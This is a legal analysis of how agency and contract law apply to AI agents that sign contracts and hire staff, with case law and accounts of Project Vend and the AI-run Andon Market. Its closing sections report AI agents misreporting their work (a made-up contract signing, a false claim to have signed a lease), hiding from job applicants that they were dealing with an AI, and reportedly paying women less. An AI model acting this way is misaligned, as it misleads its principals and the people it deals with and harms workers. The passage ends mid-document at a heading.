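Suppose a court finds that the importer's 30-day instruction ruled out the storage contract, and that the importer never ratified the contract. The storage company can still win on apparent authority if it had good reason to think the agent could sign. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that apparent authority depends on the third party's reasonable belief, not the agent's.

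### What the storage company must prove

Sections 2.03 and 3.03 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* set three conditions for apparent authority. The storage company must have believed that the agent had authority, the belief must have been reasonable, and it must be traceable to a "manifestation" by the importer, meaning words or conduct that expressed consent. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Gayles v. Sky Zone Trampoline Park* (2021) treats reasonableness and traceability as separate questions of fact and puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the apparent authority.

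In that case, the hostess of a birthday party for her son took a group of children to a trampoline park. On the park's computer form, she ticked a box certifying that she was each child's parent or guardian, or had a power of attorney from one. Another boy broke his leg, and the park tried to hold his mother to the form's arbitration clause. But the boy's mother had never communicated with the park, so she had done nothing to make it think the hostess could sign for her. The court also found the park's belief unreasonable, since the hostess had signed for ten children with eight different surnames and the staff hadn't questioned her about it.

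An agent's own word is not enough to establish its authority, because otherwise anyone could bind a stranger by claiming to represent them. AI agents often fill in online forms, some of which ask the signer to certify that they have authority. When the importer's agent ticks such a box, the storage company still has only the agent's word that it has authority.

Section 2.03 covers "an agent or other actor", so an actor can have apparent authority without being a legal agent. That wording helps a third party who has dealt with software, although DeMott and Mik disagree about whether the doctrine fits software.

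### Why the private limit does not count

The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a private limit on an agent's authority in *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc.* (1991). Towers leased a corporate jet and gave its chief pilot a fuel card. A Towers officer testified that he had told the pilot to use the card only for flights that benefited Towers, but the pilot also charged $89,025.87 of fuel for charter flights carrying other customers. The court held that the pilot had apparent authority to make these charges, and Towers had to pay the card issuer in full. Companies in the industry customarily gave such cards to pilots, and only the identity of the passengers distinguished the charter flights from the permitted ones, so the fuel sellers couldn't have known about the limit.

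English judges had not always protected outsiders in this way. In *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority*, Barnes and Oldham describe a 1794 case in which the East India Company told an agent to buy a particular kind of silk. The agent bought silk of the wrong quality, and the judge held that the contract didn't bind the company. By 1812 a new chief justice, Lord Ellenborough, was considering such deals from the outsider's side. He held a Bristol grocer to a sugar contract made by the grocer's brokers, even though the grocer's letters, read strictly, did not authorize it. In another case that year, he explained that strangers "can only look to the acts of the parties", not to private messages between a principal and a broker.

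If the importer had introduced the agent as its warehouse manager, the storage company is in much the same position as the fuel sellers, because it could see the introduction but not the 30-day instruction.

### Estoppel and the reasons for the rule

Barnes and Oldham describe two competing explanations of apparent authority. Many writers base it on estoppel, a rule that stops people from denying an appearance they created once someone else has relied on it. Others base it on the objective approach to contracts, in which a court reads people's words and conduct as a reasonable outsider would. Under this approach, if the importer seemed to consent to the agent's deals, it legally did. Barnes and Oldham argue from the early English cases that the doctrine grew out of the objective approach.

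The choice between the objective approach and the estoppel explanation could matter if the importer objects quickly. Suppose the agent signs at noon and the importer's owner calls at 12:05 to reject the contract, before the storage company has turned anyone away. On the objective approach, the company already has a contract. Its claim is weaker on the estoppel explanation because it has lost nothing by relying on the appearance of authority. The *Restatement*'s definition does not require a loss. But the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* (2025), a model jury instruction, requires the claimant to have relied on the appearance to its detriment, so a careful storage company would keep a record of the customers it refused.

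The American Law Institute also keeps estoppel as a separate rule, in section 2.05, for cases where the principal has made no manifestation. A principal can be liable if it carelessly or intentionally caused the third party's belief, or knew of the belief and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must have changed its position to its detriment. Suppose the importer had never mentioned the agent to anyone, but on day 8 its owner read an email in which the storage company thanked "your new warehouse manager" and offered to hold some space. If the owner ignored the email and the company then turned away another customer, the importer could be liable.

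### When a long contract should make a third party suspicious

Even after a clear introduction, a third party's belief about an agent's authority may be unreasonable. The Second Circuit's *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers* (1959) contains the best-known discussion of very long commitments. In 1920 Jenkins Brothers was taking over a factory and wanted to keep its managers. Bernard Lee, then 30, testified that the company's president had promised him a pension of up to $1,500 a year from the age of 60, whatever happened in the meantime. The company dismissed him at 55, and he eventually sued for the pension.

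Lee lost because the majority held that he had not proved a promise of anything beyond credit for his years with the factory's previous owner, which he had received. But the judges also considered what would have followed if he had proved the promise he claimed. The company argued that its president had no authority to make it, and compared it to a lifetime employment contract, which courts generally regarded as "extraordinary" and beyond any executive's authority.

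The judges looked at the reasons for that older rule, which were that lifetime contracts restrict the choices of future directors and shareholders, can create very large liabilities, and run for long and indefinite periods. Only the last reason applied to the pension. If the president had instead offered Lee a starting salary of $10,000 rather than $4,000, nobody could plausibly have questioned his authority, yet this would have cost the company far more. Over the 25 years Lee stayed, the extra $6,000 a year would have come to $150,000, enough to pay the pension for a century. The majority concluded that a jury could reasonably have found apparent authority.

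Because Lee had already lost on the facts, this part of the opinion did not decide the case. Judge Hand wrote separately and disagreed with it. He would have let a jury decide whether to believe Lee, but he thought a company president had no authority to make a contract lasting for the other person's life. He noted that a Texas court had refused to let a president commit a company for even three years.

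The majority's approach seems more useful for an AI agent's contracts because it depends on why length might matter. The storage contract has a fixed end and a fixed total cost of $48,000. It restricts the importer's choices at later reviews, much as a job for life restricts future boards, but the storage company may not know about the reviews. If it did know, and the agent asked for a ten-year contract, it should have checked with a person at the importer. For a twelve-month contract, the answer would depend on some of the other facts the Second Circuit listed in *Lee*, such as the size of the business, the amount of money and the business's usual practice. A large retailer might sign a $48,000 contract every week, while a one-person firm might never have signed one.

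### Lingering authority

When the importer ends the agent's mandate, the agent loses its actual authority. Under section 3.11 of the *Restatement*, its apparent authority lasts for as long as the third party can reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. Lawyers call this "lingering authority". Notice to the third party ends it. It can also end without notice, since a supplier that hears from an agent after two years of silence has less reason to assume that the mandate is still in force.

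The notice has to reach the third parties who deal with the agent. In *Towers*, the company also argued that the card issuer had known of the limit on the pilot. The Second Circuit replied that an issuer could not realistically be expected to pass such limits on to numerous merchants, and that the cardholder could take back the card or cancel it. Similarly, if the importer cancels its subscription with the AI agent's vendor, the importer's own suppliers don't learn that the agent's mandate has ended. The importer should close the agent's email and payment accounts and write to everyone the agent has dealt with, whom it should be able to identify easily from the agent's logs.

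An agent that the importer has really switched off can't go on placing orders, as a dismissed employee might, although a second copy or a message scheduled in advance could. A problem is more likely when the importer renews the mandate with narrower powers. Suppose it does so on day 30, forbidding contracts longer than a month. A packaging supplier has made six-month contracts with the agent before, and the importer has honoured them. On day 35 the supplier receives another six-month order from the same address. The order probably binds the importer unless somebody has told the supplier about the change.

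### An offer accepted on day 31

Now suppose that on day 28 the agent, acting within its authority, emails a fabric supplier an offer to buy $2,000 of fabric a month for six months. The offer is open until day 35. The importer stops the agent completely on day 30, and the supplier accepts by email on day 31.

The agent had authority when it made the offer, so the offer was the importer's own. The supplier doesn't need to show that this authority continued to day 31, because the agent does nothing that day. Under ordinary contract law, the offer generally remains open until it expires or the importer tells the supplier that it is withdrawn, and switching off the software doesn't give the supplier that notice. The importer could have withdrawn the offer with one email on day 30 and owed nothing, but once the supplier accepts on day 31, the importer owes $12,000 over six months.

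The importer might object that the acceptance went to an address nobody was reading. In Kleinberger's example, a tenant leaves a note for the landlord with the landlord's custodian, and whether the landlord has received notice depends on the custodian's actual or apparent authority. The power to send messages can be separate from the power to receive them. But a supplier that replies to the address an offer came from has good reason to think the reply will count, so lingering authority could help the supplier.

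The table gives the likely results if agency rules apply. The notice in the middle column says that the agent has stopped and also withdraws the agent's open offers. A notice that said only that the agent had stopped might leave those offers open.

| Event | The supplier received the notice on day 30 | The supplier received no notice |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier accepted the offer on day 29 | The contract binds the importer | The contract binds the importer |
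| The supplier accepts the offer on day 31 | There is no contract | The contract probably binds the importer |
| A forgotten scheduled message makes a new offer on day 31, and the supplier accepts it | There is no contract | The contract probably binds the importer, through lingering authority |

### A company email account and a payment card

An importer will probably give its agent an email address and some way to pay. The District Court of Massachusetts considered what a third party can infer from an email address in *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (2006). Albert Arillotta emailed CSX from an address at Recovery Express's domain, said he represented that company and another, and obtained scrap railcars priced at $115,757.36. His cheque bounced, and CSX sued Recovery Express. Recovery Express said he had never worked for it and had the address only because his own business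 shared its office, and the court ruled against CSX.

The judge reasoned that if an email address were enough, every employee "down to the night watchman" could bind a company to the same contracts as its president. *Email address domain name alone not sufficient to cloak agent* (Gelman, 2006) describes this as apparently the first ruling on the question. CSX also pointed to Recovery Express's website, but gave no indication that it had seen the site before making the deal. So a page that introduces the importer's agent as its warehouse manager helps the storage company only if the storage company saw the page before signing. The address itself might count for more if the importer had named it "purchasing", since the importer would then have chosen a word that suggests a role.

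A payment card is stronger evidence of authority, but mainly for the kind of purchase people normally make with one. The pilot's card in *Towers* supported his authority to buy fuel for that jet, and the importer's card would similarly support the agent's authority to buy packing tape. One card payment of $4,000 shows the storage company that the agent can pay for a month, but not that it can commit the importer to eleven more.

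Repeated payments can add to the appearance of authority. In the D.C. Circuit's *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc.* (2004), an accounting manager obtained a company card without her employer's knowledge, charged $133,254.79 of personal items to it, and paid the bills with company cheques. The appeal court held that the firm had created apparent authority by repeatedly paying the charges in full after American Express had notified it of them, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide how many payments that had taken. It rejected the trial court's view that the firm had created apparent authority by failing to read its monthly statements, because the firm might never have received them and American Express could not infer much from its silence.

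The D.C. Circuit traced the firm's troubles to its failure to separate approving bills from paying them. An importer could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent. If the agent rents storage space by the month and pays each invoice automatically, the storage company may reasonably conclude that the importer approves of the rentals, even though nobody at the importer has looked at the invoices. The payments could support the agent's apparent authority to rent more space later, but not its authority for a contract it had already signed, because the storage company wasn't relying on the payments when it made that contract.

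### A third party that knows it is dealing with AI

Suppose the agent signs its emails as the importer's "AI purchasing assistant". The storage company then knows that someone at the importer probably set up the software and chose what it could do, and that such software can make mistakes. The company cannot infer the 30-day limit from either fact, so knowing that the agent is an AI does not give it notice of what the agent may sign.

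It does make some beliefs harder to defend. If the agent offered $40,000 a month for space that the company advertises at $4,000, the company should suspect a malfunction, just as the trampoline park's staff should have wondered about the eight surnames. To settle the doubt, the company would have to ask a person at the importer whether the agent has authority, because the agent's own answer would be one more assertion by the agent.

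The opposite problem arises when the third party doesn't know that the agent has a principal. Riedl and Desai point out that the standard model of agents in computer science covers the user and the software but leaves out the third party, who needs to know about the principal to decide whether to do business with it. If the importer's agent rents the space under its own trade name, the storage company cannot trace any belief about the agent's authority to the importer. Section 2.06 of the *Restatement* partly fills this gap. A hidden principal can't rely on private instructions that give its agent less authority than a third party would reasonably have expected if it had known about the principal. So the importer could not make its 30-day limit effective by staying hidden.

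### Two AI agents

If the storage company also uses an AI agent, it may be hard to find anyone there who believed the importer's agent had authority, because the staff may not have heard of the importer until the first payment arrived. A court could look instead at what the company designed its system to check. If the system looked up the importer's website and found a statement that the agent could book storage, the company could trace its acceptance to the importer's own words.

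If the system accepted any order whose sender had ticked a box, the company would be in the same position as the trampoline park. The New Jersey Appellate Division held that the park could not rely solely on its own admission procedure to make its belief reasonable. Using software would not necessarily help the company avoid notice either. If the company's agent had read a page stating the 30-day limit, the importer would argue that the company knew about it, although courts would first have to decide whether information a program has read counts as its user's knowledge.

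### The lack of settled expectations

An importer might argue that no third party can reasonably believe an AI agent has authority to make a twelve-month contract, because there are no settled expectations yet about what AI agents may normally sign. People in the storage trade have a rough idea of a warehouse manager's powers, but one business may let its AI agent buy only tape while another lets it sign leases.

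A reasonable belief can also come from the importer's own words. If the importer writes that "our agent will arrange our storage", the storage company can understand that without relying on custom. Giving the agent a familiar job title also invites outsiders to assume it has the usual powers of that job. The fuel sellers in *Towers* could rely on what pilots normally did, and a storage company could rely on what warehouse managers normally do. An importer that wants its agent to have less power than a manager can choose a more modest title or state the limit.

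Courts have also decided questions of authority without a settled custom. Barnes and Oldham describe a dispute from 1794 in which a merchant complained that his agent had sold cotton too cheaply without first checking the price. A cotton broker testified that he would have asked first, but knew of no universal custom of doing so. The jury of merchants still found for the agent. The dispute was between a principal and his agent, so the jury did not have to consider what an outsider would have believed.

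The objection is stronger if the importer has called its software only "our AI assistant", a title that gives little idea of its powers. Because the storage company has the burden of proof, it would bear most of the risk from this uncertainty, which it could reduce by asking a named person to confirm any long contract. The trampoline park complained that checking with every parent would be an unreasonable burden, and the court answered that it could have attached a form to its confirmation email. Sending one email to the owner would be an even smaller burden for a storage company about to commit $48,000 of space to a customer it has never met.

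## Contracts that run past the review

A court may decide that the storage contract binds the importer because the agent had authority, the importer ratified the deal or the software was only a tool. In each case, the importer still owes the twelve months' rent after ending the agent's mandate on day 30.

The contract is between the importer and the storage company, so ending the agent's authority prevents new deals but doesn't cancel this one. Singapore Law Watch explains that an agent "in a sense becomes an extension of the principal" and can alter the principal's legal position. By day 30 the agent has already bound the importer to the contract, and deleting the software doesn't undo that.

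If the agent had been paying the invoices and nobody takes over when its mandate ends, the importer will soon be in breach. Article 10 of UNCITRAL's model law (2025) would prevent the importer from using the automation as an excuse, and the accompanying guide extends that article to non-performance of a contract.

### Ways out and what they cost

The importer can keep paying until the contract expires, or it can try to leave early. The table shows what it would pay in total from day 30.

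| What the importer does | Total cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the space until the contract expires | $48,000 | The importer can use the space all year |
| Gives notice under an exit clause | $12,000 | The contract allows either side to leave on three months' notice |
| Negotiates a release | About $18,000 | Both sides expect four empty months and $2,000 of reletting costs |
| Transfers the space to another business | $6,000 | The other business pays $3,500 a month and the importer pays the rest |
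| Stops paying, and the owner finds a new tenant after four months | $16,000 plus reletting costs | The new tenant pays the same rent |
| Stops paying, and the full price falls due | $48,000 | The owner finds no tenant, or doesn't have to look for one |

An exit clause lets the importer give notice on day 30, pay for three more months and owe nothing afterwards. The clause saves less the later the importer gives notice. If it gives notice after six months, it pays nine months' rent in all, or $36,000, and if it waits nine months, it saves nothing. Software could send the notice, since UNCITRAL's model law covers automated messages that end a contract as well as those that make one. But if the importer has switched off the agent that negotiated the clause, someone else has to know the clause exists.

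Without an exit clause, the importer could stop paying and move out, but the storage company could then sue for the money it lost. Common-law courts generally won't compensate a loss that the claimant could have avoided with reasonable effort. Lawyers call this a duty to mitigate, although ignoring it isn't a legal wrong and only reduces what the company can recover. If the company advertises the space and a new tenant moves in after four months, the importer owes $16,000, plus the cost of the advertising and any broker's fee. If the new tenant pays only $3,500 a month, the importer also owes the $500 difference for the other eight months, or $4,000.

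The importer can't count on this reduction. The company may fail to find a new tenant, and some US states don't require a commercial landlord to look for one, which could matter if the contract is a lease rather than a storage service. A company with twenty empty units could also argue that the new tenant would have rented one of the others anyway, so it still lost a year's rent when the importer left. The contract may also make the whole price due after one missed payment, though a court might treat that term as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

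The damages a court would probably award are a good guide to the price of a negotiated release. If both sides expect four empty months and $2,000 of reletting costs, the company stands to lose $18,000, and a payment of about that much would save them both the legal fees. The price also depends on market rent. If similar space now rents for $4,500 a month, the company can expect to earn an extra $4,000 over the last eight months, so it might accept $14,000. If market rent has fallen to $3,500, it will probably want about $22,000.

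The importer might instead find another business to take over the space, but this usually requires the owner's consent. In *Hailpern v. Dryden* (Supreme Court of Colorado, 1964), Stanley Hailpern sold his dry-cleaning business to a couple, the Drydens, and agreed to transfer his lease in a planned shopping centre to them. The Drydens could return the business if the landlord didn't consent within thirty days, but the landlord did consent. Even with consent, the original tenant may remain liable if the new tenant stops paying, so the importer should also ask the storage company for a release.

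### Contracts that renew themselves

Waiting for a contract to expire may not end it, because many service contracts renew automatically unless one side gives notice in time. Suppose the agent agreed to a clause that renews the storage contract for another twelve months unless someone gives notice at least 60 days before the end. The contract ends on about day 395, so notice is due by about day 335. The importer reviews its affairs on day 330 and again on day 360. If it overlooks the clause on day 330, it will owe another $48,000 by the next review, and the agent that agreed to the clause may have been gone for ten months by then.

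The storage company might send a reminder, but perhaps to the agent's old address. Under section 15 of UETA, the model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a message normally counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient has designated or uses for messages of that kind, and from which the recipient can retrieve it. This is true even if no individual knows it has arrived. A notice of next year's price could therefore count as received while it sits in a mailbox that nobody opens. An importer that retires the agent should forward the agent's incoming mail to a person.

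The same rule helps the importer give notice, because an email takes effect when it reaches the storage company's designated address. The importer should still check first whether the contract requires a letter.

### Undoing a contract because the AI erred

An importer facing a bill of $16,000 or more may ask a court to undo the contract for mistake. Courts do grant such requests, but a bad forecast isn't normally enough.

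The Drydens had paid $3,500 towards the $13,500 price of a dry-cleaning business, expecting to move it eventually to a shopping centre that was never built. The promoter told them that money was tight, and in 1961 they stopped paying and sued to cancel the purchase. They won at trial, but the Supreme Court of Colorado reversed the decision. It accepted that Robert Dryden wouldn't have bought the business without the prospect of moving, but found that he and Hailpern had been wrong about the future, not about any fact that existed when they signed. The court in *Wooldridge v. Exxon Corporation* applied the same principle to a lease, where one side had expected fuel sales at the site to grow.

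If the importer's agent rented space because it expected strong spring sales, and sales then fell, the importer is in the same position as the Drydens. It would have a better argument if both sides had wrongly believed that the building had a loading dock.

Section 10 of UETA applies when an electronic record changes, or contains an error, in a transmission between the parties. In the official commentary's example, a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer system changes the order to 1,000. If the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting such changes and only the buyer followed it, the buyer can avoid the changed order if the seller would have caught the problem by following the procedure too.

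Another part of section 10 protects a person who makes an error when dealing with someone else's software. Suppose a customer means to order one sofa from the importer's agent but types 10. The customer can avoid the order if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, such as a confirmation screen. The customer must also notify the importer promptly on discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return the sofas, and must not have used or gained any value from them. The importer can't remove this protection by contract.

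The importer itself can't use the protection, which covers only errors by individuals. The commentary calls an error by an electronic agent a "system error" and leaves it to the rule on agreed procedures or, if that doesn't apply, to the general law of mistake. So the importer may lose a sale under section 10, but the section gives it little help if its agent chose the wrong contract.

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law looks more promising, because UNCITRAL aimed it mainly at systems whose output is hard to predict. A country can adopt the model law without it. The guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in trade bears the risk of what the system does. Article 8 makes an exception if the business could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the business didn't expect it. The other side then can't rely on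 the action, so the business may escape the whole contract or just one of its terms.

The importer would have a good case under article 8 if its agent had offered ten times the advertised rent, since few businesses would expect that and the storage company should know it. But the parties can agree to exclude the article, and a storage company that often deals with AI agents might do so in its standard terms.

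### The programmers' state of mind in Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how hard it can be to undo a contract between programs even when the price is absurd. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but did not update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders, so the program lost access to outside prices and the supply of orders dwindled. The exchange's software then treated two customers as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available.

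B2C2 offered the best price available. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of Ethereum so that the software could keep running when the market was nearly empty. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

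Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 couldn't take advantage of this. Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, that argument depends on what the other party knew. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour during the trades could be traced to choices he had made earlier. The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. It also considered anything he had learned between writing the program and the trades.

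Boonen had not foreseen the chain of failures, and the trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect his firm. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances of the trades and not their terms. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

Lord Mance dissented because, in his view, any human trader who saw the prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody had yet relied on the trades to their detriment, and Lord Mance thought the law should allow Quoine to undo them. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to let programs make their contracts without reserving a right to check the results, and that a court shouldn't add that right afterwards.

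The majority's test depends on the software doing exactly what its programmer specified. An AI agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request, and its developer may never have thought about storage contracts. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should count when the party that made no mistake contracts through such a system. The answer matters to the importer only if the storage company also uses an AI agent. If a human manager accepted the booking, a court can ask what that manager knew.

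### Why the storage contract survives

The importer's agent decided on twelve months and sent an acceptance for that term, which the storage company received unchanged. Since no customer mistyped anything either, the importer can rely on section 10 of UETA only for its reference to the general law of mistake.

Under article 8, the importer could argue that it had instructed the software to sign nothing longer than 30 days, and couldn't reasonably have expected it to sign a longer contract. A court might accept this, or it might decide that anyone who uses such software should expect it to break instructions occasionally. But the storage company never saw the instruction and received an ordinary booking at its advertised price, so it had no reason to think the importer would be surprised.

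The importer would have the same difficulty under *Quoine*. Its belief that the agent would stay within 30 days resembles the customers' belief that the exchange would work, and the storage company didn't know the importer believed this. Lord Mance's approach wouldn't help the importer either, because a storage manager reading the contract the next morning would see nothing odd about it.

These rules can help when a message is garbled or its terms are so strange that the other side should notice. But a long contract on normal terms may be a serious misjudgment that the other side has no way to notice.

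### Suppliers and forward purchases in Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tested how an AI agent would run a small shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in the company's San Francisco office. An agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with wholesalers.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It was much worse at judging what to buy. After an employee light-heartedly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without first researching its costs. The shop's steepest loss came from buying many cubes and pricing them below what it had paid.

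Claudius also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home in the cartoon, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. That signing never happened, so it bound no one. But an agent's list of its contracts may include others that don't exist, so it is worth asking the other party for a copy of any important contract.

The second phase used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius could now compare suppliers through a web browser and see what it had paid for each item. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. It became more reliable at finding goods and selling them at a profit, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that it would have to check with a human before buying anything.

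That safeguard did not cover a promise about a future price. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price set immediately. Claudius's AI manager, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model, welcomed the idea and proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop the difference.

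At $0.80 a pound, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would have owed $60. At $2 it would have owed $540, and the proposal had no upper limit. But the shop would have paid nothing on the day of the deal, so a human who approved only purchases would have had nothing to approve. A review of the shop's weekly profits would have missed the commitment too, because any loss would have come in January.

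Both AI agents, Claudius and its manager Cash, were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law from 1958, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts for onions. Cash then cancelled the plan. The employee had objected to the plan's legality rather than its risk, and the Act would not have covered a similar deal for potatoes. Cash provided little protection because, as Anthropic notes, it shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

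A test this small can show that a particular failure is possible, but not how often an agent in ordinary business would agree to an unwise long contract. Many of the customers were Anthropic employees trying to trick the agent, which probably made failures more common. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. The first phase shows little about how real suppliers behave, because the agent's email tool couldn't reach them and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

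Neither report describes a supplier holding the shop to a long contract that it wanted to leave.

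## Hiring people through an AI agent

If the importer pays to end the storage contract, the storage company can rent the space to someone else. Hiring the warehouse worker, whom the agent recruited on day 15, is harder to undo. The worker may have left a job that someone else now has. The law may restrict when and how the importer can dismiss the worker. And an ordinary job has no end date, so the importer can't wait for the obligation to run out, as it can with the storage contract.

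An employer also takes on new duties for as long as the job lasts. It owes wages for every shift, and in some countries it must give longer notice after every few years of service. But the worker can resign, usually at short notice, so the importer may pay the worker much less than the $48,000 it owes for storage.

Switching off the agent doesn't end the job, just as it doesn't end the storage contract. Outsiders might doubt an agent's authority to promise a job for life, but few would question its authority to hire a warehouse worker at a normal wage if the importer had introduced it as the warehouse manager.

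### Dismissal in California and Sweden

Most American jobs are "at will", meaning either side can end them at any time without giving a reason. Section 2922 of California's Labor Code applies this rule to any job with no specified term, and requires only that one side notify the other. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause to fire a worker who has completed a probationary period.

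An at-will employer needs no reason to dismiss someone, but it can't do so for an unlawful reason, such as the person's race or their having reported a safety violation. If an importer's agent chose whom to dismiss and the worker alleges discrimination, the importer will want to show what the reason was, and it may have only the agent's logs as evidence. *From Hire to Fire*, an article on AI and workplace liability, warns that dismissals by AI can lead to claims of wrongful termination.

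Under Sweden's Employment Protection Act of 1982, a job is permanent unless the two sides agree otherwise. The employer needs objective grounds to end it, which can be a shortage of work or a reason personal to the worker, such as misconduct. The employer must also give at least one month's notice, rising in steps to six months after ten years of employment. A court can declare a dismissal invalid, and an employer that refuses to take the worker back may owe up to 16 months' pay, even if the worker has been there for less than five years.

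Ending an AI agent's mandate wouldn't by itself give a Swedish importer objective grounds for dismissing warehouse staff, because the warehouse would still need somebody to move sofas. Closing the warehouse probably would, since there would be no more work.

The Act also allows a trial period of up to six months, during which the employer can end the job with two weeks' notice and without objective grounds. The job becomes permanent unless one side says by the end of the trial that it will stop. Suppose the importer's agent hired the worker on a six-month trial starting on day 20. The trial would end on about day 200, when the agent might have been gone for five months and nobody else might know the date. The importer could end up with a permanent employee because nobody remembered to end the trial, much as it could end up with a second year of storage.

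### What an offer, a wage or a staff policy adds

An employer can owe compensation to someone who has not yet started work. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a Minnesota pharmacist accepted a job by telephone, gave notice at his old one and turned down another offer. The new employer then hired somebody else. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the employer had to compensate him, even though it could have dismissed him at will after he started. The court based the award on what he lost by leaving his old job and refusing the other offer, rather than the wages he would have earned in the new job. Courts in some other states reject such claims, reasoning that nobody can reasonably rely on a job that could end on its first day.

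An employer can generally lower an at-will worker's wage for future work, but it must pay the promised wage for work already done. California requires an employer to pay a dismissed worker's outstanding wages immediately, and an employer that willfully fails to do so can owe a penalty of up to 30 more days' wages. An importer whose agent ran the payroll would need somebody ready to pay the outstanding wages as soon as a worker is dismissed.

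The agent may also have set wages unfairly. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) links to an April 2026 headline reporting that an AI agent running a San Francisco shop was paying female employees less. If men and women were doing equal work there, the women could have a claim for the difference in pay, and ending the agent's mandate would not cancel it.

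A written staff policy can turn an at-will job into a more secure one. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a manual could bind the company if it implied that workers would be fired only for good cause and lacked a clear and prominent disclaimer. An AI agent writing a staff handbook may well copy reassuring phrases from other firms' handbooks without the disclaimer.

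The employer can usually withdraw such a policy later. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court let an employer end an open-ended promise of job security after a reasonable time, as long as it gave reasonable notice and didn't take away benefits workers had already earned. So the importer could replace the agent's handbook after a review, but only if it knew the handbook existed.

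People the agent turned down may also have claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the case about hiring software, the applicant had sent more than 100 applications through Workday's systems. *From Hire to Fire* reports that the court let the claim go ahead on behalf of similar applicants nationwide. An importer that checked only its payroll would miss these claims.

### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the lab gave Luna a company credit card, internet access and a $100,000 budget, and told it to design the shop, choose the stock and hire the workers. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna also set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and ran the shop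 through email, a phone line and security cameras.

Luna has claimed to have signed the shop's three-year lease, but SFist's *New Boutique In SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run By AI* (2026) reported that the lab signed it. The error resembles Claudius's story about signing a contract at the Simpsons' house, but is more dangerous because this lease exists. Someone who believed Luna might investigate the limits of the agent's authority, even though the lab had bound itself directly by signing.

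Werchota's podcast *AI Neanderthal* gives the rent as $7,500 a month. If that is right, the lease will cost $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget. A spending limit on the agent is therefore a poor guide to how much the business will owe.

Luna did make other commitments. Thirteen days after the shop opened, it reported in a post, *On Running a Real Business*, that it had started a book club and arranged consignment deals, in which the shop sells goods that still belong to the supplier. An owner who closed such a shop would have to return unsold goods and pay the suppliers for what it had sold.

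Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web reports that Luna offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who were curious about the project, because they had no retail experience. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, and explained that saying so in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". Applicants had good reason to want to know, since someone with a steady job might leave it for a shop with an ordinary manager but not for an experiment.

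Fortune described two full-time hires. Luna had hired three people by August, according to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), which includes an interview with one who worked part-time. Andon Labs wrote at the launch that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". It is the legal employer of all the staff and guarantees their pay.

Luna soon began losing track of the people it had hired. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. The workers could do little without Luna. When two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty couldn't take any payment because nobody had given the staff permission. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

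A company that ended an agent's mandate would go on paying workers who could not sell anything until a person gave them the necessary authority and passwords. This is a handover cost, the extra cost of performing an obligation without the agent that created it.

### A worker late for 17 of 23 shifts

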